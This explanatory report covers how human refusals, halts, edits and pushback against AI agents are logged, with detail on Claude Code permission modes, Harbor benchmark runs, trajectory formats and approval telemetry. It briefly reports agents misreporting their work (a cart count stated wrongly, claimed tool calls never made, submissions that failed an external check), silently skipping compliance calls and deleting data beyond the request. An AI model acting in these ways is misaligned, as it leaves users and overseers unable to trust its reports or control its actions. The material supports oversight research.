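# Recording human refusals and halts in the evaluation of AI agents

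## How people intervene in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files or operates a browser, then uses the results to choose its next step. People seldom leave agents to work entirely alone. They reject a proposed action, stop the agent partway through a task, do a few steps themselves, or tell it afterwards that the result is wrong. Each of these decisions, if the software logs it, is an oversight signal, meaning a record of a person changing, permitting or ending what an agent does. Researchers have begun to collect these signals from real use because a pass-or-fail score on the finished task doesn't measure how much supervision the agent needed.

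### The parts of a run

The harness is the layer of software between the model and the machine it acts on. It passes the task to the model, executes the model's tool calls and keeps the record. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, takes as its unit of analysis a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), consisting of the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. Approval gates and monitoring are part of the harness. A person's chances to intervene therefore depend on the harness as well as the model, and the same model can have very different intervention histories in two harnesses.

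Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free disk space in a project folder. The agent lists the files, finds a large directory named `old_results`, and issues a tool call to run the shell command `rm -r old_results`, which deletes the directory and everything in it. The harness holds the command back and shows the developer a permission prompt, a request to accept or reject the action before it executes. The developer selects "no" because the directory holds the only copy of last year's measurements. The model receives the rejection instead of the command's output, and the agent looks for something else to delete.

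A run, called a session in interactive use, covers everything from the opening request to the end of the attempt. The trajectory is the ordered record of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a "transcript" or "trace". A session is divided into turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to logging, defines a turn as starting with a user's prompt and ending with the agent's response. A turn can contain many tool calls, and a permission prompt in the middle does not end it.

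Whether the developer sees a prompt depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes several. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the developer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In acceptEdits mode, an ordinary `rm` inside the working directory runs without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. Auto-approval is execution under a standing rule, with no person deciding at that moment. The record of the same deletion therefore includes a human decision in Manual mode but usually not in the other two. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

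### Five kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in when they come and in what they change.

| Intervention | When it comes | What it changes | In the directory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Before the action executes | The action does not happen | The developer selects "no" at the prompt |
| Edit | Before the action executes | A version that the person has rewritten happens instead | The developer narrows the command to `old_results/tmp` |
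| Halt | While the agent is working | The rest of the turn or run does not happen; completed steps stand | The developer sees the deletion start and presses the stop key |
| Takeover | During the run, for one or more steps | The person acts in place of the agent | The developer moves the directory to a backup drive, then lets the agent continue |
| Pushback | After the turn has ended | The agent's next turn; finished work stays until someone undoes it | The developer writes that the measurements are gone and asks for them back |

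An edit is more informative than a refusal because it shows what the person would have accepted. People often edit a plan rather than a single command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes user tests of Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan before it starts. A person buying museum tickets can change the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' official websites to third-party sellers. Claude Code also lets the user open a proposed plan in a text editor and change it before work begins. If the log stores only "plan approved" after such an edit, it omits the person's correction.

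A halt is harder to define, because the agent is already doing something. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agentic systems and defines interruption as a control that lets the user pause or stop ongoing activity at any point. According to the paper, how well an interruption works depends on whether the system aborts at once or finishes the current step, and whether it offers a way to roll back. For example, halting `rm -r` partway through saves only the files it has not yet deleted.

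Baumann and colleagues describe a milder case in which a user asked for a README update, the agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and resent the original request word for word. Their data also contain halts that look much more like refusals. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to move from planning to execution, which makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users stopped the agent before it had changed any code, so they effectively refused the plan, even where the stop is logged as an interruption.

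A takeover, unlike a refusal, has a duration. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken interval of steps in which the human is in control, and counts a handback if the agent takes at least one action afterwards. The interval matters when crediting the agent. If the developer moves the directory by hand and the agent then reports that the disk has free space, a check of the final state will pass, although the agent did not solve the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, classes any episode completed after an intervention as assisted, even when the machine performed the last stretch alone.

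Pushback is an objection the person sends after the agent has finished its turn. Baumann and colleagues sort it into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In their examples, one user corrects the agent by pointing out an available data field it overlooked, another rejects its work by reverting what was committed and asking for a different approach, and a third reports a failure by answering a claim of success with a screenshot of the feature still broken. A "rejection" in their sense therefore comes after the work is done, unlike a refusal at a permission prompt, which can stop the agent before it deletes a directory.

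Some people intervene without writing to the agent, by discarding its output or fixing the code by hand. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, excludes silent rejections and direct edits because conversation logs do not show them.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand. This ranking is useful to interface designers, but logs record times and actions and don't directly measure effort, so classifying interventions by timing and effect is more practical for evaluation.

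### Stops that the agent makes itself

An agent can also pause to ask a question or request approval. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for questions, and Baumann and colleagues count its use separately from interruptions and pushback. This separation is right because a question, such as which of two directories the developer meant, is the agent's behaviour rather than the developer's. Whether the agent asks may reflect good judgement or a setting. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so a drop in questions after a change of mode is weak evidence that the tasks have become clearer.

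A permission prompt gives a person a chance to intervene, and the person's answer shows whether they did. An evaluator who counted every prompt as an intervention would mostly be measuring the permission settings. The harness can also stop a run and involve a person without that person having asked it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that stops the model and escalates to the human after the classifier has denied three actions in a row or twenty in total. The trajectory breaks off there much as it would after a human halt.

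### Human refusal and model refusal

In AI safety, "refusal" usually means a model declining a request. Feng and colleagues list training models to refuse harmful requests among the existing safeguards for agents, and safety benchmarks for such requests count how often a model declines them. Refusing a harmful request counts in the model's favour, whereas a human refusal usually counts against what the agent proposed.

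A dataset with a single field named "refused" counts refusals by agents and refusals by users together. If one agent declines ten harmful requests in a hundred runs, and another proposes ten deletions that its users reject in the same number of runs, both have a refusal rate of 10%. A ranking by that rate places the cautious agent and the reckless one equally, and training that rewards refusals would reward the reckless agent when users stop it.

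Software can also deny an action when neither a person nor the agent's own model has decided to stop it. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the denial as a tool result. In current versions, a non-interactive run starts in Manual mode if no permission mode is set. The harness then denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. An evaluator who reads these denials as human refusals will wrongly conclude that someone was overseeing the run.

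"Pushback" is also used inconsistently, though to a lesser degree. The abstract of *SWE-chat* counts interruptions as pushback and reports a rate of 50% of turns, while the body of the paper counts them separately and reports 45.7%. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which replays recorded sessions with new agents, uses a language model to find the actions that users pushed back on, and gives correction, objection and reversal as examples of pushback. Rates reported under the same name can be compared only after checking which acts each one includes.

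### Approving and monitoring

People supervise agents in two main ways. They can approve each action, with the harness waiting at every consequential step until they decide. Or they can monitor the agent while it works without waiting, either watching throughout or checking occasionally, and stop it if they choose.

People who approve each action before it runs object by refusing it, since there is usually nothing running to halt while the prompt is open. When people instead monitor a running agent, they object by halting it, because it presents no proposals to refuse. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic field study, describes this pattern among Claude Code users. New users approve steps individually and interrupt only about 5% of work steps. Experienced users more often let the agent run and step in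 when something goes wrong, interrupting around 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a shift in strategy, which seems a better explanation than growing dissatisfaction with the agent. A count of interruptions therefore misses whatever the new users rejected at their prompts.

Approval and monitoring both depend on the user's attention. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving is harder than it looks, because the person has to judge each decision as an expert on the task would, foresee unintended results and keep track of a plan with many steps. With monitoring, people don't have to answer a stream of prompts, but they do have to notice trouble in time. Some browser agents have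 a "watch mode" that requires direct supervision on sensitive pages such as financial websites, but Feng and colleagues caution that a user who is watching may still be complacent or distracted.

Approval is clearly better than halting for irreversible actions, since a halt may come too late. For this reason, Magentic-UI requires approval before irreversible actions and lets the user take over the browser at any other time. By contrast, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's acceptEdits mode to people who would rather review file changes after they are made, so their objections will tend to be logged as pushback or not at all.

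### Why an evaluator wants these signals

One reason to record interventions is that steering an agent takes a person's time. Kim and colleagues point out that two runs can end in the same correct result even though one needed far more steering.

Interventions also reveal actions that succeeded but were unwanted. In one case based on Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent matched a pattern against the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An automatic test for whether the old branches were gone would have passed the agent. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 breakdowns from their sessions, each visible through a developer's correction or pushback, and 10.2% of them involved actions beyond the scope of the request.

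The remaining reason concerns the supervision itself. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show how a person can have the first without the second. In their first study, with twelve employees of a large technology firm, one participant used Magentic-UI to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's account of its work listed three items in the cart. The participant read and believed this, although the cart held only two items and the browser, where the participant could have checked the cart and taken over, was open in the next panel.

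## Why automated benchmark runs contain no human decisions

Harbor is a framework for running agents on benchmark tasks, made by the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done in a computer terminal. It is the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0. In a Harbor run, a setting or script determines what happens at almost every point where a developer could have refused, halted or corrected the agent.

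### From task text to score

A run begins with a task, a directory of files that Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. Somebody writes the instruction before the run, and it stays the same even if the agent misunderstands it, whereas a developer working with the agent would add a clarification. Baumann and colleagues point out that benchmarks give complete instructions up front. The instruction may even discourage questions. Harbor's guide to converting older benchmarks permits small changes to the prompt and gives the example "write files in place without asking".

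Harbor then starts the container, an isolated file system with its own programs. Isolation limits what a bad command can destroy, so it partly replaces a person who would have refused the command. Network access is public unless the task or the evaluator restricts it. The task author can cut off the network or allow only listed hosts, which in effect refuses every other address in advance. At this stage, Harbor asks for human approval only if a task needs environment variables from the evaluator's machine, and it asks the evaluator before the agent has done anything.

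During the action loop of an interactive session, a person can step in between a proposed tool call and its execution. Harbor runs most agents in headless mode, without an interactive interface, so nobody is there to step in. Its own reference agent, Terminus-2, works through a single terminal session and never asks for user input, so the documentation recommends it only for sandboxed environments.

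Automated benchmark runs use a time limit to halt the agent. Each task can have its own limit, which is 120 seconds in Harbor's sample configuration, and the evaluator can lengthen or shorten it with a multiplier. Terminus-2 also has a turn limit, but the default is one million, so time will almost always run out first. People halt an agent because of what it is doing, whereas a timeout comes at the same moment whether the agent is about to finish or about to delete a database. Tasks with several steps get a little closer to human judgement, because the task's author can set a minimum reward for a step, and Harbor abandons the remaining steps if the agent scores below it. This threshold depends on the agent's work, but only on the part that the tests measure.

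Finally, Harbor runs the test script, which usually inspects the state the agent left and writes a number to a reward file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. No later turn follows in which a user could object. By default, Harbor counts a missing reward as 0 when it averages the results, so a run without a reward looks like a failure, whatever ended it.

The evaluator can still interrupt the whole job from the keyboard. Harbor's usage statistics, which go to its developers, distinguish interrupted commands from completed ones and count cancelled trials (Harbor's word for runs). But they describe the job as a whole and don't include the reason for the interruption, so stopping because of an alarming command from the agent would look the same as stopping to fix a typo in the configuration.

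### Three causes of a missing decision

A log can lack human decisions because no person was present, because a standing rule had already settled the choice, or because a person did decide but the record had no field for it. These causes need different remedies. If nobody was present, the log has no decision to recover, so the evaluator has to recruit people and run the tasks again. If a rule settled the choice, changing the permission setting may be enough. If the record lacked a field, better logging would have preserved the decision.

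They can also occur separately. A developer who watches Claude Code in acceptEdits mode is present, but the mode approves file edits automatically. In Manual mode, a developer who rejects a command makes a real decision, but an export of the session may omit it.

All three apply in a typical benchmark run, so removing one changes little. An observer watching a Harbor job would have no prompts to answer. Even with prompts turned on, the standard trajectory format has no dedicated place to record the answers.

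### Permission settings fixed in advance

When Harbor runs an agent such as Claude Code, Harbor delivers the task and grades the result, while the agent's own harness determines which tool calls need approval. The settings below cover Harbor's reference agent, its general-purpose runner for other agents, and Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which a user starts with the `-p` flag.

| Configuration | What happens to an action that would normally need approval |
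|---|---|
| Terminus-2 in Harbor | It executes, since the agent never asks |
| Harbor's ACP runner, `permission_mode: allow` | The runner allows it |
| Harbor's ACP runner, `permission_mode: deny` | The runner denies it |
| Claude Code with `-p`, no permission mode set | Claude Code denies it unless a rule or another program approves it |
| Claude Code with `-p`, tool approved beforehand | It executes without a prompt |

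ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, is a common interface between agents and the programs that run them. The runner's permission setting can be `allow` or `deny`, with no value for "ask a person", and Harbor's sample configuration uses `allow`. In Claude Code, `-p` also removes some decisions that users make before a task starts. A user who opens an unfamiliar project interactively has to say whether they trust the folder. According to Anthropic, a `-p` session skips this dialog and the approval prompt for each tool server the project lists. It connects to those servers even in a folder the user has never trusted, unless the user adds another flag.

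Somebody chose each of these settings, which is a kind of human decision, and Harbor stores that choice in the job's configuration file. But the person made this one decision before the agent acted, and it applies to perhaps thousands of actions.

Setting `allow` has the same effect as a supervisor who selects "yes" every time. Real users do nearly the same, accepting almost all of Claude Code's prompts. A benchmark that approves everything therefore reproduces most human answers and gets only the refusals wrong, but those are the answers most needed to evaluate supervision.

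### Records without a field for the decision

Harbor stores trajectories in the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), now at version 1.8. Several agents besides Terminus-2 produce it under Harbor, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Step*, a reference page for one implementation of the format, lists the 13 fields of a step:

- the step's number, source, message and time
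- the model's name, reasoning effort and reasoning text
- the tool calls and the observation, meaning their results
- usage metrics, the number of model calls and a marker for copied context
- `extra`, which accepts any additional data

The source can be "system", "user" or "agent". No field is reserved for whether a call needed approval, who gave it or how long they took.

Pushback fits this format well because it is a message from the user, but a refusal at a permission prompt fits badly. It would probably appear as a tool result, and only its wording would distinguish it from a denial by a rule or a classifier. A developer could put the decision in `extra`, which has also been available on individual tool calls and their results since version 1.7. The implementation from the Go programming-language project (2026) also includes a free-text `notes` field for the whole trajectory. Either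 field could hold the decision, but without an agreed name and set of values, two laboratories would probably record the same refusal differently, and a file that left it out would still be valid.

Evaluators should keep the agent's original session files alongside the ATIF version. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* describes loading an original file as lossless, though only the same agent can load it. ATIF files work across agents because Harbor converts them, but the conversion could easily lose details specific to one agent's permission system.

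Telemetry, the stream of events that a program sends to a monitoring service, might fill the gap. Claude Code emits a `tool_decision` event for permission decisions and a `tool_result` event for the outcomes of tool calls. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, explains that `tool_decision` distinguishes automatic approvals from user approvals. In Claude Code issue 26059, a bug report on GitHub, a user described starting an event collector and triggering tool calls in an interactive session and a non-interactive `-p` session. The interactive session emitted both events, but the `-p` session emitted only `tool_result`.

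The log from that test omitted no human decisions, because a `-p` session has no prompt for a person to answer. It did omit the evidence that a rule had approved the call, which matters when someone pools logs from automated and interactive sessions. Suppose a company records 1,000 tool calls, 100 of them from interactive sessions, and users reject 10 of those 100. The refusal rate is 10% where people could refuse, but 1% across all calls. If every call had a decision event, an analyst could identify the automatic approvals and exclude them.

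It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the fault. Niemi lists `tool_decision` among the events from both Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic agent. Anthropic gives Cowork's terminal type as "non-interactive", so a session with that label can apparently emit the event. But people use Cowork through a desktop app, so this is weak evidence about `claude -p` on a server. Anyone who depends on the event can check by triggering one tool call in their own version and seeing whether both events arrive.

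Published datasets have the same gap on a larger scale. Baumann and colleagues compare *SWE-chat* with ten earlier datasets of agent work, none of which contains human prompts. Eight of them, including SWE-smith-trajectories and Multi-SWE-bench_trajs, contain tool-use trajectories, while AIDev and AgentPack lack those too. The comparison favours *SWE-chat*, as tables introducing a new dataset usually do, and it has no column for permission decisions, so even a dataset listed as having human prompts might not record refusals. It is still good evidence that researchers cannot find pushback by reanalysing the older datasets, because pushback is itself a human prompt.

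Training data may also omit human decisions. Harbor's documentation describes turning successful trajectories into examples for fine-tuning a model. A model trained only on these examples would learn from many completed tasks but from no case of a user rejecting a command.

### A passing score for an unwanted deletion

Suppose a task author turns the earlier disk-space request into a benchmark task. The instruction asks the agent to bring a project folder below 500 MB without breaking the program. The test script might look like this:

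```bash
#!/bin/bash
size=$(du -sm /project | cut -f1)
if [ "$size" -lt 500 ] && pytest /tests/test_app.py; then
  echo 1 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
else
  echo 0 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
fi
```

The agent finds `old_results` and runs `rm -r old_results`. The folder is now small enough and the program still works, so the script writes 1. In the interactive version of this task, the developer refused the same command to keep last year's measurements.

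The problem isn't visible in the trajectory either. The trajectory contains a step with "agent" as its source, the `rm` command as its tool call and an empty result. The step could have been exactly the same if a developer had read the command carefully and approved it.

The author could make the grader catch the deletion by adding a line that checks whether `old_results` still exists, or by having it inspect the agent's actions as well as the final folder, since Harbor can pass the trajectory file to a separate grading container. Either way, the author has to know beforehand that the directory matters. The developer knew because the measurements were their own, but the files in the container belong to nobody, and nothing about them would prompt the author to write the check.

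Adding a reviewer at the end only partly solves the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a run in which the tests pass and a reviewer examines a compact summary of the changes. The record may still not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In the disk-space task, a summary that covered only source code would not show any deletion.

### What evaluators gain by leaving people out

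Cost is the most obvious reason. Harbor's example command for cloud machines runs 32 trials at once, and its hosted service accepts up to 1,000. One person could not carefully answer permission prompts from 32 agents, and most research groups could not afford to hire 32 people for each new version of a model.

Automation also makes results easier to reproduce, because every agent gets the same instruction, starting files and tests. Harbor asks people who convert a benchmark to run the same agents and models on the original and converted versions several times, then compare the average scores. With human supervisors, that comparison would also require people who behave alike on both sides, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt almost twice as often as new ones. If one laboratory used novices and another used experts, part of the gap between their scores would come from the supervisors.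 Automated runs still vary somewhat. Terminus-2, for example, samples the model's output with some randomness by default, so a second attempt at the same task can turn out differently.

Graders are also less likely than a trusting user to accept failed work. Jarmak reports on 1,750 trajectories from four models. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A person who relied on the agent's own account, as the participant with the pizza order did, might have accepted many of the failed submissions.

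These are strong reasons to keep automated benchmarks for measuring what an agent can do unaided, but they don't justify treating the score as a forecast of supervised use. Jarmak complains more broadly that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, with permissions and review interfaces around the model. Publishing the permission setting next to every score would be a modest improvement, because readers would then know if, for example, every action had been approved.

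### Human-on-the-Bridge

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) tries to keep expert judgement in automated evaluation by moving the experts' work to before the runs. Bousetouane argues that human review scales badly because a team has to test many combinations of models, prompts, tools and policies, and reading every trajectory is slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

The experts describe the domain and write traps, which are situations designed to make the agent fail. They also write scoring guidelines, audit rules, policies for when something goes wrong, and "juror personas", the perspectives from which language models will later score the agent. A program called ProofAgent Harness then applies all this automatically. It converses with the agent over many turns, records the trace, has the jurors score it and links the scores to evidence. Bousetouane contrasts the experts' role with that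 of a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision, and a human on the loop, who monitors the run. People on the bridge write the policy by which the software judges every run, but they neither take part in its decisions nor monitor it.

Automating the runs saves considerable reviewer time. The study covers finance, healthcare and code generation, with 470 trials of 50 turns each, or 23,500 agent turns. If a reviewer spent only 30 seconds on each turn, reading them all would take about 196 hours, and reviewing the next version of the agent would take another 196.

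The method also finds faults that a check of the final answer misses. Some agents claimed to have logged or updated something without calling the tool that does it. Others silently skipped mandatory compliance calls. These are the study's most convincing results, because anyone can compare the claim or the rule with the trace, even if they distrust language models as jurors. The jurors' scores deserve more caution, and Bousetouane reports them separately from the faults that can be verified from the trace. He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and the study uses the company's own software to test the approach, so replication by another group would be valuable.

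For the disk-space task, an expert could write an audit rule against deleting any directory that the instruction doesn't name. The software would then flag `rm -r old_results` in every run, a clear improvement on the test script. But the rule contains only a general judgement the expert made in advance. It can't record whether a developer facing the prompt would have read the command before selecting "yes", how long that would have taken, or whether someone watching the agent would have pressed the stop key before all the measurements were deleted.

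## Recording a refusal at a permission prompt

A permission prompt is the easiest place in a run to record a human decision, because the harness has to wait for an answer before it can continue. Once the person answers, the harness has the proposed action, the time the prompt appeared and the person's choice. Claude Code, Codex and several toolkits for building agents already log part of this, but an evaluator who relies on their logs without checking them can mistake a rule's decision for a person's or miss a refusal.

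### The approval sequence

When the agent in the earlier example tries to run `rm -r old_results`, the model writes a tool call containing the command and an identifier, and the harness compares the call with its rules before executing anything. According to *Human in the Loop*, a documentation page for the Strands Agents toolkit, the software first checks whether the application's developer has allowed the tool in advance, then whether the user has chosen to trust it for the session. It shows a prompt only if neither applies. If the person approves, the tool runs. Otherwise, the software cancels the call. The model receives a message about the outcome in either case.

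Each step can produce its own event. The table compares the events an evaluator would want with those that, according to Anthropic, Claude Code exports through OpenTelemetry, an open telemetry standard.

| Step | Event worth writing | What Claude Code exports |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Call identifier, exact arguments, time | No separate event; the call appears in the raw model response if the user turns on logging of API bodies |
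| Rule check | The rule that matched, and whether it allowed, denied or required a prompt | A `config` label on the decision event, without the rule |
| Prompt | Exact content shown, time shown | With tracing on, a timed record of the wait |
| Decision | Who decided, the choice, how long it holds, any edit, reason, time | `tool_decision`, with the choice and its source |
| Execution or cancellation | The result or error, or a statement that nothing ran | `tool_result` for calls that ran, nothing for refused calls |
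| Message to the agent | Exact text the model received | No separate event; the text appears in the next raw request, under the same API setting |

Recording six events for one command preserves evidence of the request if the program crashes, or the developer closes the laptop, while the prompt is still open. A harness that writes a single record after the decision would leave no sign in these cases that the agent had asked for permission.

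All six events need the same call identifier so that they can be joined later. Claude Code uses `tool_use_id`, which appears in the decision event, the result event and the saved session transcript. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format is internal and changes between versions, so a program that joins the events to the transcript can break with any release. Claude Code also numbers its events, but the numbering restarts with the process, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Sorting by time first, then by number, keeps the events in order.

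### What Claude Code and Cowork write

If the developer selects "no" at the prompt, Claude Code writes an event along these lines:

```text
event.name       tool_decision
event.timestamp  2026-10-05T10:00:49Z
tool_name        Bash
tool_use_id      call-4
decision         reject
source           user_reject
tool_parameters  {"full_command": "rm -r old_results"}
```

The last line is missing by default. Unless someone has set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, the event contains the tool's name but not the command, so an evaluator can see that a person refused a shell command but not whether it was a deletion or a directory listing. For a study of refusals, it is best to turn this setting on before the first session.

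The `source` field separates human decisions from automatic ones. In an interactive session its six values mean the following.

| `source` | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Accept or reject | A rule, setting, permission mode or earlier session grant decided without a prompt, or the request for a prompt failed |
| `hook` | Accept or reject | A hook, a program that Claude Code runs at set points, returned the decision |
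| `user_permanent` | Accept | The person chose "yes" and asked not to see the question again, which saves a rule |
| `user_temporary` | Accept | The person approved once, or allowed file access for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | Reject | The person dismissed the prompt without answering |
| `user_reject` | Reject | The person chose "no" |

Evaluators should report `user_abort` separately from `user_reject`, because someone who dismisses a prompt may object to the action or may have remembered something they wanted to tell the agent first.

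The decision event records when the person decided but not when the prompt appeared. Tracing supplies the second time. It records each tool call as a span, which is an interval with a start and an end. Within that span, Claude Code records one span for the wait on a permission decision, named `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`, and another for the execution. The length of the wait is an upper limit on how long the person considered the action. If someone approves a long script after one second, that is good evidence that they did not read it, but a wait of twenty minutes could mean that they studied it carefully or that they were away. Tracing is a beta feature and is off by default.

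Claude Code also logs `permission_mode_changed`, which gives the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. An analyst can use this event to tell when refusals stopped only because the developer had switched to a mode with fewer prompts. When the model declines a request, Claude Code logs `api_refusal`, so human and model refusals at least have different names in the logs.

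For Cowork, Anthropic documents the same decision event with the same six sources but fewer fields. It lists the tool's name, the decision and the source, but no call identifier or arguments. The arguments are in `tool_result`, whose decision type for Cowork can be "accept" or "reject". It is unclear why "reject" is possible, because Anthropic also says Cowork logs `tool_result` when a tool completes execution, which a refused tool should not do. Perhaps Cowork logs a result for refused calls, or perhaps "reject" never occurs. Refusing one action in a test session would show which is true. If Cowork logs no result, the evaluator has to match the refusal to an action by tool name and order, which is unreliable when the agent proposes two similar calls in a row.

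### Codex, the Agents SDK and Inspect

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a close equivalent. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a `codex.tool_decision` event, which records whether a tool call was approved and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. A `codex.tool_result` event adds the duration, success and a snippet of output. Another event at the start of the conversation records the approval policy, so an analyst can see which kinds of action Codex could have asked the user to approve. As with Claude Code, these events are sent only if someone turns on the export.

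Some denials come from neither a configuration rule nor the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setting that sends eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the person. The Codex app displays the outcome as Approved, Denied, Aborted or Timed out, sometimes with a risk level. Anyone counting human refusals should exclude sessions with this setting or check how their version of Codex labels them. Another setting keeps some categories of prompt interactive and rejects the others automatically, so one session can contain both human and automatic denials.

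Default settings also determine whether the developer sees a prompt before the deletion. Codex recommends its Auto preset for folders under version control. This preset lets it run commands in the working directory without asking, so it could delete `old_results` without a prompt. The stricter `untrusted` policy requires approval for commands that can change files.

*codex_cli_sdk/permissions.rs*, a source file from a Rust library for Codex, distinguishes four answers to a permission prompt: approve the action, approve all identical actions for the session, deny the action, or abort. According to the comments in the code, a denial means that the agent should try an alternative, while an abort stops the session until the user's next command. Logging both as "denied" would lose whether the person wanted the agent to try something else or stop.

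With the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, the application has to provide the permission prompt. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run records a pending item, pauses at the end of the turn and returns all pending approvals in a list named `interruptions`. The name could mislead here, because the list contains requests by the agent, not interruptions by a person. The application collects the answers and resumes the run from its saved state, which can be stored in a database in the meantime.

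A person can also tell the SDK to keep approving or rejecting the same tool for the rest of the run, and the saved state preserves that instruction. One pending approval can cover a batch of actions in a computer interface, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A refusal applies to the whole batch, even if the person objected only to the click, so the log should list each action.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) evaluation framework, can put a person into an otherwise automated benchmark run. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes the command-line option `--approval human`, which sends every tool call to a person for a decision. By default, that person can approve, reject or terminate. Terminating ends the run, so in this report's terms it is both a refusal and a halt.

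Inspect's human approver cannot modify a call. If the agent proposes a larger deletion but the overseer would only let it delete `old_results/tmp`, the overseer has to reject the call and see whether the agent proposes the smaller deletion. Inspect will therefore tend to produce more refusals than an interface that lets the overseer edit calls, even with the same overseer and agent.

An approver in Inspect can be a program instead of a person. UK AISI's *Approvers* describes policies that send only selected calls to a human, and custom approvers that can approve, reject or escalate to another approver. In an example from Meridian Labs, the approver is a short function that rejects any call whose arguments match a list of blocked patterns. An evaluator who wants to score human decisions should first reject one call on purpose and check whether the transcript records the approver's name, the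 decision and any explanation.

### Where the record misleads

Auditing is a main use of these logs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI triage agent that reads the original request, tool activity, approval decisions and results, then helps the security team distinguish between expected behaviour, mistakes and incidents that need escalation. An auditor mostly needs to know whether an action had permission, while an evaluator of oversight needs to know whether a person gave that permission at the time and what information they based it on.

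Standing permissions cause the largest errors. Suppose a developer approves a test command, asks Claude Code not to prompt for it again, and the agent then runs it 200 more times. In an interactive session, the log contains one `user_permanent` accept and 200 `config` accepts, which is accurate if the two are counted separately. In sessions that run through Anthropic's Agent SDK or with `-p`, Claude Code labels the later matches `user_permanent` too, so the log records one human decision as 201. (This assumes that the events arrive at all, given the fault reported for `-p` sessions.) In those sessions, Claude Code also logs calls that match a deny rule in the user's personal settings as `user_reject`, although the user may have written the rule months ago.

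Labels can also change between software versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a failed permission request as `user_reject`, but it now records `config`. A team that upgraded mid-study could see recorded refusals fall without any change in its agent or its developers, so every log should include the version number.

Claude Code records no `tool_result` event for a refused call, and the decision type on that event is always "accept". A refusal rate computed from these events, which are a natural starting point because they contain the durations and errors, will always be zero. The analysis has to start from the decisions and attach results where they exist.

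An edited action usually looks like an approval. Anthropic notes that a permission decision can rewrite a call's input, so the parameters on the decision event may differ from those on the result event. If detailed logging was on, an analyst can recover edits to shell commands by comparing the two.

A permission prompt can register a refusal when nobody meant to refuse. *Approval workflows*, the documentation of a small approval library called ai-tool-guard, gives an example in which a request that nobody answers in time returns `approved: false`, with a reason stating that it timed out. If the log keeps only the first field, the timeout will look like a supervisor's refusal. Strands Agents by default treats only "y", "yes" and the programming value `True` as approval, so someone who types "ok" would apparently cancel the call.

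None of these labels records why the person refused. `user_reject` covers a developer who spotted a dangerous deletion, one who misread a safe command, and one who preferred to do the job by hand. A compulsory text box for the reason would make refusing slower than approving and so push people towards approving. An optional box, or an interview after the session, avoids that pressure but leaves some reasons unrecorded.

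Of the details a log can omit, what the person saw is the hardest to recover afterwards. Strands' terminal prompt shows the tool's name and its input. For `rm -r old_results`, that would include the directory's name but not the fact that it holds the only copy of the measurements. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence needed to judge an agent's choice is often spread across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of its examples, an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data that the user had required it to keep. The log should record what the person saw, because approval from someone who saw a list of the files is much better evidence of consent than approval from someone who saw only the command.

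### A minimal record

Nine fields are enough to avoid most of these errors:

- **Action:** the exact call as the agent proposed it.
- **Decider:** a named or numbered person, a particular rule, or another model.
- **Decision:** allow, allow with an edit, refuse, dismiss or no answer.
- **Scope:** this call, the session, or all future sessions.
- **Content displayed:** the text and any preview on the screen.
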